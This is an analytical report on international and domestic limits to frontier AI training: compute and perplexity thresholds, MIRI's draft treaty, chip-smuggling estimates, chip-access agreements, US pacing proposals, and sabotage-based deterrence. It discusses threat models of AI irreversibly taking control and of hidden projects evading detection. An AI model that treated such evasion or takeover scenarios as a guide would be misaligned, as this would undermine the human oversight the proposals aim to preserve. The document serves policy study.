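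Chips do much the same work to produce these attempts as to answer users' questions, which also makes training harder to distinguish from serving. One proposal that Koopmanschap and Barten compare sets a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for training after the pretraining stage. The example would exceed that limit many times over by either way of counting.

A developer can also improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer. If the model reasons through 100,000 tokens before it answers, instead of 1,000, it uses 100 times as much compute on the question. None of this counts as training, so a limit on the size of training runs restricts a model's abilities less if its owner can afford to run it for a long time. Dean and Larsen's system avoids part of the problem by counting all of a company's chip-hours, but somebody still has to decide which jobs make models more capable.

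### Limiting what a model can do

A limit on capability would address the danger more directly than a limit on compute. A company could promise, for example, to stop training a model once it could break into well-defended computer networks by itself. More efficient training would not loosen this limit. But developers can calculate compute before training, while they often learn what a model can do only afterward. Inspectors would also have to confirm that they were testing the right model, and Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of capability testing is at an early stage.

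Pachocki proposes using perplexity, which developers can calculate for any model without deciding which abilities to test. They give the model a text that it has not seen in training. If it gives probability pᵢ to the correct token at position i in a text of n tokens, then:

log-perplexity = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ)/n

A lower score means better predictions. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, and a score of 0.76 means about 47%. OpenAI's models began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics at a score of about 0.76. He expects further new abilities at 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

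Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not exceed it until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Altman supports the idea, according to The Standard's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric*. But PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Pachocki did not suggest a number or a date for the first limit.

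A perplexity limit would not loosen as pretraining became more efficient, because a better method improves the score at any level of compute. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) quotes a METR employee who, speaking personally, prefers perplexity to compute for roughly this reason. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, hopes that other companies will publish their scores.

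Pachocki himself warns that comparing laboratories is difficult because they train on different mixtures of data and test on different texts. Microsoft's head of AI made the same objection, according to PYMNTS. Models also divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict a passage equally well, with the logarithms summing to −200 for both, the one that divides it into 250 tokens scores 0.80 and the one that divides it into 200 scores 1.00. Laboratories could correct for this by scoring per character instead of per token, but they would still need a common text that none of their models had seen.

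The measure also leaves out most of what happens after pretraining. Pachocki acknowledges that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without improving its perplexity. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more capable. A 2023 agreement among developers not to go much below GPT-4's score would have done little to stop that progress.

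*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that a model with lower perplexity does not always make more correct predictions. For example, suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. The first gives the right answer a probability of 60% on nine questions and 1% on the other, for a log-perplexity of 0.92. The second gives the right answer 60% on eight questions and 40% on two, for a log-perplexity of 0.59. The second model scores better, although it favours the wrong answer twice and the first does so only once, because the first model's confident mistake raises its log-perplexity so much. This matters less over billions of varied tokens, but a small difference in perplexity between two models is still weak evidence about which is more capable.

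Outsiders can't reproduce OpenAI's scores, because the test text is the company's own internal code. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of this code. He also reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the published curve may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's suggestion, and thinks that just seeing how each company's scores change from one model to the next would be useful at first.

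That would be enough for a promise by a single company. The company could give an evaluator a sealed copy of a test text, promise not to go beyond a specified score until its safeguards improved, and let the evaluator test each new model before anyone used it. It would not need to compare itself with its rivals unless its promise depended on what they did.

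## Proposals for holding non-signatories to a limit on AI training

An AI company can invite an evaluator to check its promise, but an agreement to limit training would also need a way to deal with governments that don't invite evaluators. No such agreement is in force, so the evidence on how to treat non-signatories comes from proposals and from US export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

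### A draft treaty

The most detailed proposal comes from the governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty led by the United States and China. The treaty would stop progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which might take decades.

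Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer would have to submit its code and data beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. Many existing models exceed the limit, and anyone can download some of them, so the draft also bans using more than 10²³ FLOP to train such models further.

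Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Each government would have 120 days to find these clusters and register their location, type and number, and would then update the register every 90 days. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. They assume that each chip works about 2.5 times as fast as in the earlier example, because it uses a quicker number format and spends less time idle. On their figures, 128 chips could reach the limit in three months.

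Members would also ban research that makes training much more efficient, and admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours. But every member of an Executive Council would have to consent to such an inspection, and at first the only members would be the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of its own secret sites, leaving the other to rely on intelligence gathering.

In a separate post, MIRI says that countries joining the coalition could use its computers for permitted work, and that poorer members would get technical help. Countries that stay outside would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them. Members would also ban imports of outsiders' AI services, much as members of the Atlantic tuna commission banned fish from some non-members. Under the draft, members would need authorisation to sell outsiders other chips made with 28-nanometre or newer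 technology, a category that includes the processors in phones and many cars.

If there were credible evidence that a country was developing superintelligence or was about to, members could respond with sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, or time was short, any member could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. That member would have to announce its target and the conditions under which it would stop, and the Executive Council would review the action. A member that wanted to leave the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and remove or disable its large clusters in that time, and it could still be targeted afterwards.

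The draft leaves some room for a non-signatory to promise to follow the limit. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects its nuclear sites under an arrangement with the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan, where most AI chips are made, could do the same for AI. Another non-signatory could also register its clusters and admit inspectors, and it would face the same penalties as a member if it broke its promise. Staying out would give it little extra flexibility, however, because a limit as low as 10²⁴ FLOP is almost useless without inspections.

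This design would work only if the United States and China both joined and outsiders depended on chips that members control. The members' threats would also have to be believable, and somebody would have to discover a forbidden project before it succeeded.

### Would the United States and China join?

Scher and colleagues concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. They think both are essential. They expect that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries stopped, another would probably catch up within a couple of years.

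One advantage of an agreement between the two countries is that each would expect that if it left, the other would resume training. Each country's restraint would therefore depend on the other's, as in the small treaties that are stable in Barrett's model.

If China joined, the United States would have to give up most of its export controls on China and trust the monitoring instead, because the draft presumes that members may sell each other AI chips. Under Amodei's plan for pacing, the United States would keep those controls while seeking China's cooperation on safety. An American government that agreed with him would find the draft hard to sign even if it feared superintelligence.

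### What export controls show about chips as leverage

Chips could give a coalition leverage because so few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) reports that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three manufacturers, while each item controlled by the main group of nuclear exporters has between 6 and 59.

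Large numbers of AI chips have still reached China despite the American controls. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a median of 140,000, and that these made up between 1% and 40% of the training capacity China acquired that year. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) put the smuggled total through 2025 at 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's computing power for AI.

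The table shows how many 90-day training runs these chips could support at once, based on the earlier figures that a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 32,000 H100s and one of 10²⁴ needs 320. The chips in the CNAS estimate are counted as H100s, although some were probably less powerful.

| Estimate of smuggled chips | Number | Runs of 10²⁶ FLOP | Runs of 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2024, median | 140,000 | 4 | 440 |
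| Epoch AI, through 2025, low | 290,000 | 9 | 900 |
| Epoch AI, through 2025, median | 660,000 | 20 | 2,100 |
| Epoch AI, through 2025, high | 1.6 million | 50 | 5,000 |

The smuggled chips are spread among many buyers, so they would be hard to bring together. But a low limit is much harder to enforce, as the last column shows. Controls that stopped 99.9% of the smuggling in Epoch AI's median estimate would still let through enough chips for two training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP.

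The estimates are uncertain because they extrapolate from known cases. Nearly 300,000 of the H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's estimate come from indictments and investigative journalism. In one American case, a Texas company and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 over a scheme to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. At about $31,000 a chip, that is roughly 5,000 chips, less than 1% of Epoch AI's median estimate.

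Trade statistics provide a separate check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Comparing the two countries' records resembles the method that exposed the unreported tuna catch, and it has a similar weakness. Two countries can value or classify the same legal shipment differently, so the gap is consistent with smuggling but doesn't prove it.

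Chinese developers also have other sources of computing power. In 2025, Huawei reportedly aimed to make 400,000 Ascend 910 chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* judged this too few for the largest training runs, because several developers would share the chips and many were defective. Developers can also rent chips abroad. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent, but this figure covers the whole market, and China's share would be smaller. Renting is easier to police than smuggling because the country where the chips are located can cut the customer off.

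The biggest weakness in the export controls may be political. In December 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales to China of the H200, a more powerful version of the H100 chip. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the resulting rule could permit exports of up to one million chips, more than Epoch AI's median estimate of all chips smuggled through 2025. A country deciding whether to break a limit would therefore have reason to doubt that chip sellers would keep refusing to sell to it.

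In one respect, this record is a much fairer test of a plan that leaves China outside the coalition than of the MIRI draft. If China joined, the largest destination for smuggled chips would be inside the coalition, and the remaining outsiders would have much less money and expertise.

### Would outsiders believe the threats?

Refusing to sell chips costs a coalition some revenue, and banning foreign AI services may even benefit its own companies. Outsiders should find these threats fairly easy to believe, at least if the coalition is united. The risk of using military force, however, depends on who the outsider is. The United States and China could credibly threaten a small country with few allies, but an attack on a data centre in Russia could start a nuclear war.

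MIRI offers North Korea and Iran as precedents, but neither is very encouraging. North Korea left the NPT and built nuclear weapons, and Scher and colleagues admit that sanctions did not stop it. Iran's opponents damaged its nuclear programme with the Stuxnet computer worm, discovered in 2010, and with air strikes in 2025. The attacks may have delayed Iran, but the United States and Israel were at war with it again in 2026.

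The draft's answer is that governments would accept greater losses if they thought an outsider might kill everyone. This is reasonable, and a government that believed the danger was real might well carry out a threat that would otherwise be a bluff. But the threat would deter the outsider only if it knew that the governments believed this. MIRI also warns that if members doubt they can stop a forbidden project, they may abandon the treaty and join the race. An outsider that expected this might conclude that it only had to get far enough ahead to create that doubt.

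### Would anyone find a breach in time?

A forbidden training run would need only 128 chips. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether intelligence agencies could find a site with 1,000 chips, and they expect a site with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

A smaller site is harder to find but has to stay hidden for longer. If the coalition has a 10% chance each month of finding a site with 128 chips, a three-month training run there has a 73% chance of finishing before the site is found. With 16 chips, the same run takes two years, but if the monthly chance of discovery is only 2%, it still has a 62% chance of finishing.

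One such run would not produce superintelligence, since developers have already trained much larger models. The limit is deliberately far below the level that Scher and colleagues think dangerous, so the coalition could miss several breaches before one mattered. That margin shrinks as training becomes more efficient, so the draft also bans research into more efficient training. The ban would not bind an outsider, which could hire researchers who want to continue. MIRI proposes that members forbid their citizens to fund, teach or assist such work anywhere, and that researchers who move abroad to do it risk arrest. It also proposes paying researchers to do safer work. These measures might be more effective than searching for chips, because perhaps only a few hundred people are critical to developing the most advanced models.

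### Trading chips for regulation

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement is milder. It would regulate large training runs without necessarily banning them. Its members would sell the most advanced chips only to countries whose regulation of AI meets international standards. A new International AI Agency would set the standards and check compliance, as the IAEA does for nuclear material.

The plan starts by giving each advanced chip a unique identity and recording every sale. Belfield thinks reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to begin. Random audits would follow, and later chips could help confirm their location, because a chip that has moved far away takes longer to respond to a signal. In the last stage, and not before, members would withhold chips from countries that don't take part.

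An outsider could promise to regulate its developers to the same standard as signatories without accepting any other political commitment. The agency would check whether it had done so, and a country that failed would lose access to new chips until it complied. The penalty would take effect slowly, because the chips the country already had would keep working. If a country started level with its rivals and could add no computing power while they doubled theirs every year, it would have half as much as they did after one year and an eighth after three. The penalty might not deter a government that expected to reach its goal within a year.

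Belfield expected China to stay outside the agreement because China was hostile to the export controls and Americans feared espionage. He answered the charge that his proposal was antagonistic by arguing that the controls already denied China advanced chips, and that his agreement would at least give it a way to earn back access. The H200 decision weakens that argument, since China can now hope to buy powerful chips without accepting any regulation of its AI. Belfield also described smuggling as relatively small, which is hard to reconcile with the later estimates.

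He also acknowledged that countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which buy many chips but had no effective regulation of advanced AI, might resent a system that let others decide what they could own. Another problem he acknowledged is that the plan depends on the best models still needing enormous numbers of chips. If better methods let a country manage with the chips it already has, the threat to withhold new ones would lose most of its effect.

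### Starting with domestic rules

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, would begin without any foreign partner. In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options for American law:

- a temporary pause, during which companies use all their computing power to serve customers
- a rule that at least 70% of computing power, for example, serves customers and 25% goes to safety research that companies publish
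- a ban on using any model in AI research until perhaps nine months after its training ended
- a maximum level of risk, which independent assessors would estimate for each company

Auditors with extensive access inside the companies would enforce these rules. China would be an outsider, which raises the fear that it would overtake the United States. According to the proposal, China trails by about four to eight months but would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods. Like the outsider in the oil example, China would gain when others held back, but it would also have less to copy.

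China could respond with similar rules, and the United States could then tighten its limits. If China sped up instead, the United States would relax them. This gives China a reason to promise restraint, but the only penalty for breaking the promise would be a return to the race. The proposal includes no Chinese counterpart to the American auditors, so the United States would depend on intelligence and whatever access China offered.

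The proposal uses illustrative numbers to show how much risk a country might accept when a rival is unrestrained. It assumes a 75% chance of AI irreversibly taking control if companies develop it at full speed. American regulation might reduce this to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. That would mean allowing each of three companies a risk of about 1% a month, for a combined risk of 40% after about 17 months. A safety regulator would not normally accept risks close to these, but the proposal does because it assumes that China might not hold back.

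The same group, the AI Futures Project, prefers an international deal. Its *AI 2040* describes a future in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox's *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises the deal's main provisions. Developers would publish their research, companies in several countries would reach similar levels of capability, and each government could destroy the other's newer chips if the deal collapsed. Other countries with major AI projects or a part in chip production would join later.

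Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep up with the legal ones. The remaining 1% of about 20 million H100-equivalents would be 200,000, enough for six simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. That would be disastrous under the MIRI draft, which freezes progress, because a hidden project could slowly overtake everyone. It is less serious if the legal projects keep advancing, although the hidden project could read all their published research.

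Critics doubt the political feasibility of these proposals more than the monitoring. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says the chip supply is easy to control, because the companies and factories are all in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands have interests and leverage of their own, and would bargain for technology, exemptions and security guarantees. Friedman is more convincing, since a country that makes an indispensable machine can demand a lot in return for not selling it.

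Another critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan explains how to watch and destroy chips but not how the two governments would make decisions together. In the comments below it, a defender of the plan accepts that a country falling behind usually has more reason to want a deal than the country in the lead. The two governments may therefore never want one at the same time, unless both fear the technology itself.

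### Deterrence by sabotage

Rival powers might also hold each other back without an agreement. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence proposed in 2025, states would sabotage any rival's aggressive bid to dominate the world through AI before it succeeded. They could start with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, bomb the data centres. MAIM's proponents think it already describes the position of the leading powers, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

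Under such a system every state is an outsider, and any state could promise to stay below a stated level of capability. Rivals' intelligence agencies would check whether it kept the promise, and a state caught breaking it could lose the project and perhaps the data centre. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* proposes a version in which many countries, and an international organisation controlling computing resources, could stop dangerous projects. They would announce in advance what would make them act. This would give countries such as France and Britain some influence, but it would also mean that more governments could make a mistake.

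One important weakness of the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that a missile launch is unmistakable, whereas a bid for dominance may look like an ordinary training run or leave no sign outside the building. If rivals had a 5% chance each year of wrongly attacking an honest project, the chance of at least one attack in ten years would be about 40%. The project's owner would have less reason to stay below the limit and more reason to hide or defend its data centres, which would make them harder to monitor. Friedman makes a related criticism of the mutual destruction of chips in *AI 2040*, arguing that making both sides vulnerable does not necessarily make them stable.

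Sabotage might also fail. Thieves or spies can copy a finished model in hours, and destroying one data centre leaves a copy in another intact. A state could therefore deter a long, visible build-up more reliably than the last few weeks of a successful project.

### Damage, escalation and power

An oil producer that cheats lowers the price for a while, and an overfished tuna stock can recover. But if superintelligence is as dangerous as Scher and colleagues believe, one undetected project could do permanent damage, and no later penalty would help. The risk also accumulates over a long agreement. If there is a 2% chance each year that a secret project succeeds, the chance that one succeeds within 20 years is about 33%.

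Scher and colleagues reply that a halt only has to be safer than the race it replaces. This is sound if the risk from racing is anywhere near their estimate. They also argue that cheating brings no real advantage because a violator would endanger itself. But that danger would not deter a government that thinks it can control the AI it builds, and such governments are the most likely to cheat.

Escalation is a more immediate danger. Under the draft, members agree not to retaliate against a justified attack, but a non-member has made no such promise and may regard the attack as an act of war. Scher and colleagues answer that states already attack weapons programmes they fear, and that written conditions make misunderstandings less likely. That may be true when the evidence is clear, but when it isn't, a rule that permits attacks based on "credible evidence" could make a false alarm more dangerous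 by giving a legal justification to a government that would otherwise have hesitated.

These plans could also entrench the countries and companies that are already ahead. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could amend the treaty by themselves, while other members could only make recommendations, so a country that joined would be accepting whatever limits the two later chose. One reply is that the race itself could leave one company or government with far more power than any treaty would, and that *AI 2040* would deliberately spread advanced AI among several countries. But a middle-sized country would still have good reason to stay outside and promise to respect the current limit without committing to later ones. The coalition could make that choice more attractive by selling chips to outsiders that admit inspectors, but this would give them less reason to join.
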